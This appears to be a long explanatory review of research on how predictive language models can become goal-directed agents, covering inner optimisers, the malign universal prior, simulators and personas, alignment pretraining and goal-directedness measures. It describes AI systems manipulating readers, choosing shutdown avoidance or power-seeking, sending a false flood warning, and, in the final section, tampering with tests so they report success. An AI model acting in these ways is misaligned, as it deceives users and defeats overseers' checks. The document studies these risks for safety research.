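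The simplicity argument works only if a capable model has one central objective, whose length we could compare with that of other objectives. Hubinger and colleagues set aside the possibility that the model is a collection of rules of thumb, because they think predicting people must require some optimisation. The later finding that Gemma switches between planning and improvising suggests that models, at least small ones, combine optimisation with rules of thumb. Such a model might search at many points in its computation without having a single overall objective.

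A predictor could also be dangerous without having a goal itself. If the best way to answer a question were to search through possible programs and run one, the predictor might run a program that does have a goal. A pure predictor would have no reason to avoid this, unlike an agent that wanted a good outcome. The paper suggests having models do more of their reasoning in written steps, so that no single internal calculation is large enough to contain such a search.

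### Counting possible models

Some writers argue that training is more likely to produce a deceptive model than one that behaves well for its own sake, because there are more possible models of the deceptive kind. They reason that countless long-term goals could lead a deceptive model to behave well in training, whereas few goals would produce a model of the other kind.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to sort training pictures into ten categories, and we show it 1,000 new pictures. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and in almost all of these about 10% of the labels are right. If every way were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance. Yet real networks often label most new pictures correctly, even though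 they are flexible enough to memorise random labels. Training must therefore make some solutions far more likely than others.

Defenders of the counting argument can answer that they never meant to count every possibility equally, and that simpler models should count for more. This is a reasonable reply, but the argument then depends on which goals are simpler for a network to represent. The discussion *how likely are malign priors over objectives* similarly argues that when several models would behave identically in training, which one appears depends on the biases of the training process. Researchers understand those biases poorly.

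The objection applies equally to arguments for safety, such as the claim by Bengio and colleagues that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss. Their bound allows for selection through the factor C, but the rarity of dangerous predictors is no evidence that C is small. An argument that C is small has to be based on what training rewards.

Training could favour agent-like functions even if they are rare. The speculative preprint *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) estimates that such functions make up a vanishingly small fraction of all functions, but also claims that training reaches them quickly. Both claims depend on a definition of agency that Kapelko admits is formally weak, so neither is good evidence about real models.

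An inner optimiser would be a particular problem for the rarity argument because a single mechanism could coordinate thousands of errors. In Bengio's chatbot example, 10,000 independent errors had a 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of occurring together, which is like getting about 66,000 bits right by coincidence. If a search with a harmful objective took only 1,000 extra bits to specify, and each bit halved its chance of appearing, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁰¹. That is still tiny, but it is more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ times larger. Training that favours compact mechanisms could increase it further.

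Bengio and colleagues answer that it doesn't matter whether an inner optimiser or something else causes the errors, because few predictors would have the required pattern of errors either way. They add that training would penalise false explanations that contradict the predictor's other answers. That penalty may well make a harmful search harder to sustain, but it doesn't determine how many bits the search would take, and how rare such predictors are depends on that number.

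### How researchers could test the rarity premise

An appendix to Bengio's paper divides the problem into parts that researchers could study separately. Within a narrow band of loss, it bounds the share of dangerous predictors by

exp(K + K₀ + log N − S)

S measures how rare any one dangerous pattern of errors is, and N is the number of such patterns. K₀ measures how much the random starting settings favour them, and K measures how much training could favour them by accident. If S were 1,000, K₀ and log N were each 50, and K were 100, the bound would be e⁻⁸⁰⁰. If K were 900 instead, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

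K depends on whether dangerous predictors differ from harmless ones in ways that affect training, such as the size of their gradients. Suppose one predictor in a million is dangerous, but one in a thousand is dangerous among those with unusually small gradients. Training that produces only predictors with such small gradients could then make a dangerous one 1,000 times as likely, even though nothing in the training refers to harm.

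Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for such differences among predictors with similar losses. To avoid creating dangerous predictors, researchers would need a harmless substitute, perhaps predictors that underestimate one kind of invented risk in a coordinated way. If gradients or other features of training predicted which networks did this, K would be large for the substitute. If they didn't, the result would support the safety argument for that kind of error, though dangerous predictors might behave differently.

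Researchers could test rarity itself by searching narrow loss bands. To do this, they could train many networks from different random settings, or use a version of gradient descent with added noise, which could explore many networks with similar losses. The paper leaves these tests to future work.

### Agents inside a predictor's hypotheses

Even if training produced exactly the predictor its developers intended, agents could influence its answers from inside the theories it uses to explain the data. Christiano made this argument in 2016 about an ideal predictor that uses the "universal prior", a set of starting beliefs proposed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The predictor treats every computer program as a possible source of its data and gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count more. It discards programs that contradict the data.

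Such a predictor learns very well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a theorem for yes-or-no sequences that some program can compute exactly. On these sequences, the predictor's total number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. But the theorem doesn't limit when those mistakes happen or how serious they are.

Christiano observed that some short programs simulate entire universes, and that intelligent beings might evolve in them. If these beings realised that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make decisions, they could try to control the part of their universe that the program outputs. They would make this output match the real data for a long time, so that their program kept its weight, and then change a prediction that mattered. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) states the conclusion that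 many of the programs would contain agents who try to influence the prior and succeed.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which this could matter. People give the predictor data from a sensor, ask it what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and then act on the prediction. Beings who controlled enough of the predictor's weight could insert advice into the prediction that served their own aims.

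The honest program, which describes what is really happening, may not have the most weight, because it has to specify both our physics and one sensor out of everything in the universe. Suppose this takes 600 bits, while a program with simpler physics takes 550, including the bits needed for its inhabitants to aim at our sensor. The second program would have 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, times the weight of the honest one, and data on which the two agree could never reverse this. The argument therefore depends on bit counts that nobody knows. Aiming at the places where predictions matter most might pick out our sensor in fewer bits than describing it directly, or it might take more.

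Some critics doubt that the beings could control the output at all. A program's rule for reporting its output can be independent of the physics it simulates, so its inhabitants may be unable to tell which part of their universe it reports, or whether a change there becomes a 0 or a 1. Christiano suggested that they could work out the simplest possible rules and send messages through many of them at once. This would help only if the rules they could guess had enough of the weight.

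The LessWrong post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another difficulty. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program can't run it to find out what it would predict. According to a reply to the post, understanding a method well enough to exploit it often takes much less computation than using it. For example, a person can work out that 7¹⁰⁰⁰ ends in 1 without writing out its 846 digits. The prior's uncomputability therefore doesn't rule out exploiting it, though doing so may still be infeasible.

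Cole Wyeth, who was previously more sceptical, gave the argument some credence in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Any predictor of our universe has to run somewhere inside it, but the universal prior does not account for this. Wyeth thinks this mistake might allow manipulation, but still has many reservations about whether the attack would work.

The argument has little direct bearing on today's networks, which can't simulate a universe for billions of years to predict a word. It matters more for Bengio's design, whose target probabilities also start from a preference for short explanations. Bengio and colleagues reply that the ideal predictor can represent malicious agents without being one. They argue that if such agents became its main explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking it for its explanations. The predictor would also rate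 harm from those agents as likely, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

That reply works well for agents in our own world, such as a group that plants false reports, but less well for Christiano's beings, because they would exert influence by making a harmful action look safe. The safety theorem wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it measures danger by the ideal predictor's own probabilities. Bengio's group assumes that the starting beliefs and data don't steer the predictor towards harm. If Christiano is right, that assumption could fail even if nobody in our world tries to manipulate the predictor.

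## What happens when a predictor learns to imitate agents

Christiano's simulated beings are far from any model that exists today, but language models already have to predict ordinary human agents. People wrote most of the training text, usually for some purpose, and much of it is about other people with their own goals. A model that predicts such text well can also generate it, including the words of someone pursuing a goal.

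### From predicting people to goal-directed text

For *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the finished story, David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. To predict what David will write, a model needs some representation of what he wants and of what Linda doesn't know.

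A program can use such a model to write text one token at a time, much as Evo 2 writes DNA. Suppose a story opens with a woman who needs at least £900 for her car and a buyer who offers £700. In a likely continuation, she refuses and points out the new tyres. If a user then types that the buyer walks away, she may call him back and offer a small discount, or ring somebody else. Within the story, she works around obstacles to reach one outcome, so she meets the behavioural definition of an agent. But if the user rewrites the opening from the buyer's side, the same model will produce arguments for a lower price.

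### The simulator and its characters

The pseudonymous writer janus built a general account on this observation in *Simulators* (2022). The essay calls a model trained to predict a "simulator" and the characters and events in its output "simulacra". It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern how people move without favoring anyone's goals. A language model can continue the speeches of two enemies in the same scene. It may also end the scene, and both characters and their plans then disappear. Stories about ambitious villains often end in their downfall, so a good predictor will often write that ending, even for a clever villain.

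Janus uses this to derive the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the model's own. The thesis combines Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with the assumption that agents can be predicted. It also implies that a better predictor won't necessarily simulate more skilled agents, because it will also be more accurate at predicting a poor chess player's mistakes.

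In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds similarly described language models as playing roles. In their view, as summarised in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), the model simulates a weighted mixture of all the characters that fit the text so far. If a story begins with a doctor sighing over a scan, the doctor may be kind, exhausted or a fraud. Each new sentence makes some of these more probable and others less.

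According to janus, the writer Gwern Branwen said that people who use predictive models for long enough begin to think of them as agents that care only about playing roles. In reply, janus argues that an agent that valued accurate prediction should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down, but pretraining rewards none of these behaviors.

This reply covers only what training rewards. The essay limits its claim to models that have learned the objective their developers intended, so it does not rule out an inner optimiser. Simulated characters can also cause harm, even if they are distinct from the simulator. If someone connects the output to a bank account, a simulated fraudster can take real money, even if the network itself does not have the goal of committing fraud.

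### What to ask a predictor

If a language model can simulate anyone who might have written a text, users have to decide whom they want it to simulate. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, examines this problem. It treats the model as predicting what text would reach its training data. A prompt is then an observation that a certain text exists, from which the model infers what kind of world would contain it. For example, from the observation that people find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, a predictor can infer that the treasure was probably there yesterday.

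To tell such a predictor that something is true, users have to show it text that would be likely if that were true. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution, which is what most real documents with that heading would have to say. When the heading also called the document a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution, but the text didn't show whether this was the best it could do.

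Now suppose someone gives a far better predictor the same heading, dated next year. The predictor has to weigh how such a page might come to exist. To use invented numbers, a joking or mistaken author would produce the page 10% of the time, while people who had solved the problem and a harmful AI trying to influence its readers would each produce it 50% of the time.

| Explanation | Before the prompt | After the heading | After adding endorsements |
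|---|---|---|---|
| The author is joking or mistaken | 98.9% | 94.7% | 0.2% |
| People have solved the problem | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| A harmful AI wants to influence readers | 1% | 4.8% | 90.7% |

Given only the heading, the model will probably produce a joke or a mistake. To avoid this, the user adds endorsements from leading researchers and news reports of independent checks, which a joking or mistaken author would obtain only once in 10,000 cases. But a sufficiently capable AI could forge the endorsements or fool the researchers, so this evidence doesn't make the third explanation, a harmful AI, any less likely relative to the second. By nearly ruling out jokes and mistakes, the user has raised the chance of getting a harmful AI's text from about 5% to 91%.

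The predictor in this example writes what a harmful AI would probably write, and that text might manipulate the person who reads it, even though the predictor has no wish to harm anyone. Hubinger and colleagues think this could be dangerous even if the predictor is much less intelligent than the AI it imitates. They compare it to taking advice from a human researcher who is trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. The danger presumably grows with the predictor's ability, though, since a weaker predictor would write less effective manipulation.

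The problem gets worse as real AI systems improve. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a machine. As machines overtake people in other fields, asking for excellent work in those fields will increasingly mean asking for a machine's work. The method is also least useful when harmful AI is likely to appear soon, which is when people need it most, because an accurate predictor will include that AI in its predictions of the future.

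One proposed remedy is to describe a world in which nobody could have built such an AI, perhaps by adding news that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But this also makes the prompt less probable. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1% to the disaster, and 1 in 100,000 to the disaster and a human solution together. If it also assigns 1 in 10,000 to a harmful AI already existing and being able to fake the news, that explanation is ten times as likely as a real disaster and a human solution, and the user is no better off than before.

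Splitting the research into many short, separate questions would make each prompt more plausible. However, if each answer independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating a harmful AI, about one in every 1,000 answers would be expected to do so. People also couldn't safely feed one answer into the next prompt, because a year's research appearing overnight is itself suspicious. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning can safely provide work at or slightly above human level, but not work beyond what any human society could produce.

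All of this assumes that a predictor draws consistent conclusions about where its prompt came from, but the models the researchers tested didn't. One model often judged news articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, yet it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. But when the researchers had it write an article about the future of AI, it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". Its further training to follow instructions may have taught it to describe itself that way.

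### Why imitating a good agent can produce a poor one

A predictor can score almost perfectly at imitating an expert and still do badly when it has to act. Douglas and colleagues explain one reason with the example of a stock trader who has private information. The trader buys when a share is about to rise and sells when it is about to fall, and so always makes a profit. A model trained on the trades without the information learns that buying and selling are equally common and that both lead to profit. If it then trades by itself, it picks one at random and predicts a profit either way. That prediction is unfounded, because a purchase is evidence that the share will rise only when the buyer has the private information.

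Language models are prone to what researchers call auto-suggestive delusions, in which a model treats its own guesses as evidence. This happens because each word a model produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. If a model wrongly guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, it predicts later text as if a knowledgeable writer had supplied the name, and it repeats the mistake with more confidence.

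Douglas and colleagues measured the effect by training a small network on a game in which players open a padlock by setting 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were always the same, and the last five were random. The players in the training data knew the whole code, so they never needed a second try. The network could learn only the first ten positions of the code, but it also learned that the lock opens once a player has set the last five switches.

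The researchers then trained the network further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. The gap between its predictions that the lock would open and what happened fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero is a perfect match. Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no information about the last five switches. A network trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time. Imitating experts therefore taught the first network most of what it could do, while training on its own attempts made its predictions of success more accurate.

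Douglas and colleagues identify a second problem, predictor-policy incoherence, which arises even when nothing about the situation is hidden. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

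Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. One in eight wins by playing three diamonds. Half start with a heart, and half of those win, so a quarter of all players win that way. Twice as many winners therefore started with a heart as with a diamond, and a model asked for a winning player's first move will choose a diamond only a third of the time. Starting with a diamond was a bad sign in the data because most players who did so lost through their later choices. The model would avoid those choices, since after one diamond it predicts that a winner plays two more. Its first move is too cautious because it reflects how the players in the data would continue, not how the model would.

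Training the model on its own winning games corrects this step by step. In the first set of games, a third start with a diamond and always win, while two-thirds start with a heart and win half the time. The winning games are therefore split evenly between the two cards, so the retrained model chooses a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise this to two-thirds, four-fifths and eight-ninths. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process approaches an optimal strategy in any finite game of this kind that ends in a win or a loss, if the first model gives every possible action some chance.

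The card game also qualifies the claim in *Simulators* that a predictor can produce more capable behaviour than any it learned from. The random players win 3 games in 8, and the model that imitates the winners among them wins 2 in 3 before any retraining. That is much better than the average player it learned from, but well short of winning every time.

In a test with noughts and crosses, the researchers trained a network on all 255,168 possible games and had it play as the winner against an opponent that moved at random. It averaged 0.71 when it went first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two rounds of training on its own games raised the average to 0.83. However, their measure of the incoherence rose from 4.48 to 4.63. A fall would have been better evidence that the theory explained the improvement, but the theory guarantees a fall only after many rounds, so this result doesn't contradict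 it.

These were tiny networks playing simple games, and nobody has shown how much either problem limits a large language model. But if the theory is right, a bigger model or more data of the same kind won't remove the problems, because they come from learning by watching an agent instead of by acting. Douglas and colleagues suggest deliberately keeping such flaws to make simulated agents less capable in dangerous areas. The correction they describe trains a model on the results of its own actions, which Bengio's rule of consequence-invariant training forbids. A developer who follows that rule may have to accept a predictor that makes a mediocre agent.

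### What models learn from text about AI

The data also contain AI characters, from murderous computers in films to the scheming systems that safety researchers describe. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, asked language models of different sizes many questions about their goals. Larger models more often expressed a desire to gain resources and to keep their goals from changing. This could be an early sign of instrumental goals, or it could show that larger models are better at predicting what an AI in a story would say. Answers to a questionnaire can't show which explanation is right.

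In a more recent experiment described by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Training a model on descriptions of how an AI behaves can therefore change how the model behaves when it plays that AI.

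In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others they added millions of artificial news articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems make high-stakes choices, good ones for one model and bad ones for the other. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two actions to choose from, one of which served an aim such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power.

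| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, first set of questions | Harmful choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, with thousands of documents for each one, so the fall to 9% may partly reflect memory. The second set is a better test because it had no matching documents. The good examples worked just as well there, but the bad ones made no difference. A model that picked at random would make the harmful choice half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that good examples help than that bad ones do harm.

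Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their good documents show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, which may explain the difference. A model that has read almost nothing about AI has few such examples to draw on when it faces a difficult choice.

Some of the effect survived further training. All the models were given the same training to follow instructions and avoid harm. When then prompted to behave well, the ordinary model still made the harmful choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to such text may make bad behaviour easier to remove later, but when they added it only towards the end of pretraining, some of the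 harm lasted.

The good documents lowered the models' scores on general tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The runs were too expensive to repeat, so the researchers couldn't see how much the results vary by chance. Each test is also a single choice between two written options, and a model that picks the right option might behave differently during a long task.

### Whether a character outlasts its prompt

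In a base model, a character lasts as long as the text keeps it likely. The model's weights don't change while it writes, so a new prompt starts with no trace of the previous character. Tendencies from training do carry over between prompts. Training made Tice's models more or less likely to choose the harmful action across thousands of separate prompts, by changing how they predicted an AI assistant would generally behave. Such a tendency can do harm if millions of people use the model, but it differs from a goal that the model pursues whatever character it is playing.

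Christiano's test is whether a system can serve one aim as readily as another. A base model will argue as convincingly for being shut down as against it, depending on what the story calls for. Sceptics can fairly conclude that a plea against shutdown is evidence of what the story required, not of what the model wants. Marks and colleagues give an example from Claude Opus 4, which is an assistant rather than a base model. They began its private reasoning for it with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal, which it completed with "making paperclips". They consider it extremely implausible that anything in the assistant's later training encouraged this goal, whereas it is common in stories about dangerous AI.

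Their account of assistants extends the simulator view. Pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They explain emergent misalignment the same way. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training a model on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. They think it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, as one might ask about a character in a novel, without assuming that the underlying network wants anything.

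One experiment suggests that the selected character can influence text in which it doesn't appear. A user writes that a coin toss will decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid, such as planning to poison a city's water. The model then continues the user's message, not the Assistant's reply, by predicting how the coin lands. In one case, it predicted the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The bias appeared across many versions of the test, but the base model typically predicted each result about half the time.

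So the preference came from further training, and it persisted outside the setting in which the Assistant normally speaks. But this doesn't always happen. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

Marks and colleagues describe several views of the network that produces the Assistant character. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop at any time. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In between, further training might add a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. For example, if developers rewarded a model for holding users' attention, it could learn to switch to whichever character a user finds most engaging, so the system as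 a whole would pursue attention even if none of its characters did.

Marks and colleagues doubt the strongest version of the alien-agent view, because trained assistants mostly behave like base models outside conversations, but they don't claim to have settled the question. They describe models built by their own employer, and several of their examples are single cases. They expect the Assistant to explain most of the behaviour mainly because training can more easily reuse characters the model has already learned than build a new agent from nothing. That reason weakens as developers do more training after pretraining. Programs that learned chess and Go only by playing themselves became very good at winning without human characters to imitate, so Marks and colleagues accept that enough training of this kind could also give a language model goals that belong to none of its characters.

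## How outcome-based training and tool access turn predictors into agents

Companies now train language models a good deal after pretraining. Some of that training rewards results, and Marks and colleagues thought this kind of training might produce goals that don't belong to any character the model plays. To turn a base model into a programmer that can repair faulty software on its own, for example, a company would usually train it in two more stages and then connect it to tools.

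### From a base model to a working programmer

A base model given a bug report may continue with a fix, a second bug report or another user's complaint, because training selected it only for how well it predicts existing text.

The company first trains it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

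1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so if A leads by 1.1 points, people should choose it about 75% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the model starts to do what people ask. Training has also begun to select answers for their effect on a reader, which Bengio and colleagues regard as one source of unintended agency. A confident explanation of a repair that fails can beat a hesitant explanation of one that works. But each reward depends on one judgement of one answer, so this stage gives the model little practice at carrying out a plan.

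The next stage rewards completed tasks, so it selects directly for goal-directed behaviour. The company gives the model thousands of broken programs to fix, and an automated checker gives a reward of 1 if an attempt passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The reward may come after a hundred steps, and training strengthens whatever steps led to it, such as rereading an error message or undoing a change that made things worse. Soares thought long tasks require this kind of recovery from surprises.

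Finally, the company puts the model in a scaffold that lets it open files, run programs and save notes. The model can now act and see the results, although this step doesn't select for any behavior. Those results give it information that a pure imitator lacks. The stock-trading model described by Douglas and colleagues treated its own guesses as evidence, but a model that can open a file doesn't have to guess what the file contains.

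| Stage | What training newly selects for | What the system can newly do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fit to existing text | Continue any text |
| Human preferences | A reader's approval of one answer | Follow instructions |
| Completed tasks | Success at the end of many steps | Recover from mistakes and keep going |
| Memory, tools and a loop | Nothing, unless training continues inside the loop | Act, see the results and adjust |

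In practice, developers often run the third stage inside the scaffold, so that rewards also shape how the model uses its tools and notes.

### What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. If a repair takes 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, about one attempt in a million succeeds, so a model rewarded only for success almost never receives a reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that checking the work after every token avoids this exponential dependence on length.

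Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model can already do. Some have found that it mostly "sharpens" the model, making its best existing answers more frequent, and that sampling from a sharpened version of the base model can match or beat reinforcement learning. Others report new abilities. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training matters. It applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems to the same partly trained model, either directly or after training it on worked solutions. Direct reinforcement learning raised the chance of solving a problem both in one try and at least once in 32 tries, so it did more than make the model's best answers more frequent. After training on worked solutions, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the model.

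Reinforcement learning can make a behavior common even if it appears in only a small share of the training data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters trained on mathematics answers, only 5% of which included full reasoning. The model mostly gave short answers, and many were wrong. With reinforcement learning, it quickly became as accurate as a model trained entirely on full reasoning. Its answers also grew longer, because long answers were more often correct and so were rewarded more often.

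Reinforcement learning could also make a rare habit of cheating or ignoring instructions more common, if it earned reward. So behaviour that first becomes common during reinforcement learning may still have been learned from human text.

### A predictor combined with a search over actions

Ruoss and colleagues turned a chess predictor into a player by adding a rule that picks the best-scoring move. A company could build an agent for the real world in the same way, without training the predictor on rewards. Suppose a predictor estimates the probability that a parcel arrives by noon after each possible action. It gives 0.9 for driving over the bridge, 0.6 for taking the ferry and 0.2 for waiting. A short program carries out the action a that maximises

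Q(parcel arrives by noon | situation, do(a))

and the van heads for the bridge. If the bridge closes, the predictor's estimate for it drops to 0.05, and the program sends the van to the ferry instead. The two together form an agent, though neither half is one alone. The predictor doesn't favour early parcels, and the search knows nothing about bridges.

Better predictions may make such an agent more dangerous even if its goal stays the same. If the list of actions included sending a false flood warning to clear the road, and the predictor correctly gave this a 0.97 chance of success, the program would send the warning. Accurate predictions would not prevent this, so safety depends on which actions the program considers and whether it checks for harm before acting.

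### Why general agents need a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable agent must at least encode a predictor. This is a partial converse of the idea that a predictor plus a search makes an agent. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals, whereas Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem applied to agents that cope with changes to their environment.

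The environment in the proof has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching several states in a certain order, or completing either of two such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The agent's choices then reveal what it has learned. For example, suppose a robot pushes a door that sometimes sticks. Someone asks it to achieve either "at most k openings in 100 pushes" or "more than k", and to commit to one with its first action. A competent robot chooses the likelier result. If its choice switches when k reaches about 80, the robot acts as if the door opens 80% of the time. Repeating this for every action in every state produces a full table of what leads to what. If P is the true probability of a transition,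 the error in the table is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a door opens 80% of the time and a robot does half as well as the best possible robot, the error in the estimated probability of the door opening is at most 0.08 when the robot can handle goals with 101 steps, and at most 0.008 when it can handle goals with 10,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails at long tasks must therefore encode an accurate model of its surroundings.

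Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five possible actions. Each of their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The researchers also prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't see everything.

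A system can contain an accurate model of the world without being an agent. The recovered table, for example, holds all the same probabilities as the agent's behaviour, but it does nothing until somebody uses it to plan. The agents in the theorem are also given their goals, so the proof doesn't show that they would acquire goals of their own. It shows that their behaviour contains the information in the model, but not that they use the model to plan.

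The theorem does support the worry that pure predictors are easy to convert into agents. Richens and colleagues point out that one can use an accurate world model to find good strategies for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. Someone who has such a predictor needs to add only an objective and a search procedure to build an agent. Both are harder to supply in real environments, where the number of possible actions is enormous and few objectives are well defined.

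### How researchers measure goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, but sometimes errs, can predict each move with an average log probability of

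0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese or always avoided it would score 0.69, because both behaviors are equally far from random.

The score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. Even an accurate weather model scores zero with respect to the weather if nobody acts on its forecasts. The score also depends on which outcome researchers choose to test. A language model that reliably writes particular words is trivially goal-directed towards writing them, which reveals little about the model, and a system with a goal nobody thought to test may appear to have none. The score also can't always distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for that state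 as for the outcome. For example, if the mouse could get the cheese only by first getting money, it would score at least as high for getting money as for getting the cheese.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability. They score

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

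and estimate the full result by testing each part of a task separately. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measured skills should give 18 cm, and it builds a tower of 17 cm. Its score is then 2/3, so it used only part of what it could do.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with blocks whose heights could be measured only roughly. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, meaning full use of their abilities toward a goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go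 for it" helped only a little. These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also studied a model's internals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to the look of particular mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers could decode a rough map of the maze and several planned moves from the model's internal activity.

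The model also went after useless keys. When the door was removed, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When it could choose between two equally short paths, one with a key on it, it picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key. Nothing in the task rewarded this. One plausible explanation is that the model was following a pattern from its training text, since keys in stories and games are nearly always worth having.

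All three methods measure pursuit of a goal that researchers have named or at least suspected. Arghal and colleagues summarise *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) as arguing that behavioural measures break down when goals are vague or several agents interact. None of the three studies measured the same language model before and after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* made that comparison, but for mathematical ability. The formula Everitt and colleagues used would suit a before-and-after comparison of goal pursuit, because it corrects for the later model's greater ability.

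### When passing the test replaces doing the task

Suppose a company wants a model to write working software but rewards it for passing tests. At first, the model attempts a real repair 90% of the time and passes the tests in 60% of those attempts. The other 10% of the time, it tampers with the tests so that they always report success. The company then repeatedly retrains the model on its successful attempts. Each round multiplies the frequency of a method by its success rate and divides by the overall success rate. Tampering rises from 10% of attempts to 16% after one round, 59% after five and 95% after ten. By then, 98% of attempts pass the tests, but successful real repairs have fallen from 54% of attempts to 3%. The calculation assumes that the model gets no better at real repairs, which training would normally improve too.

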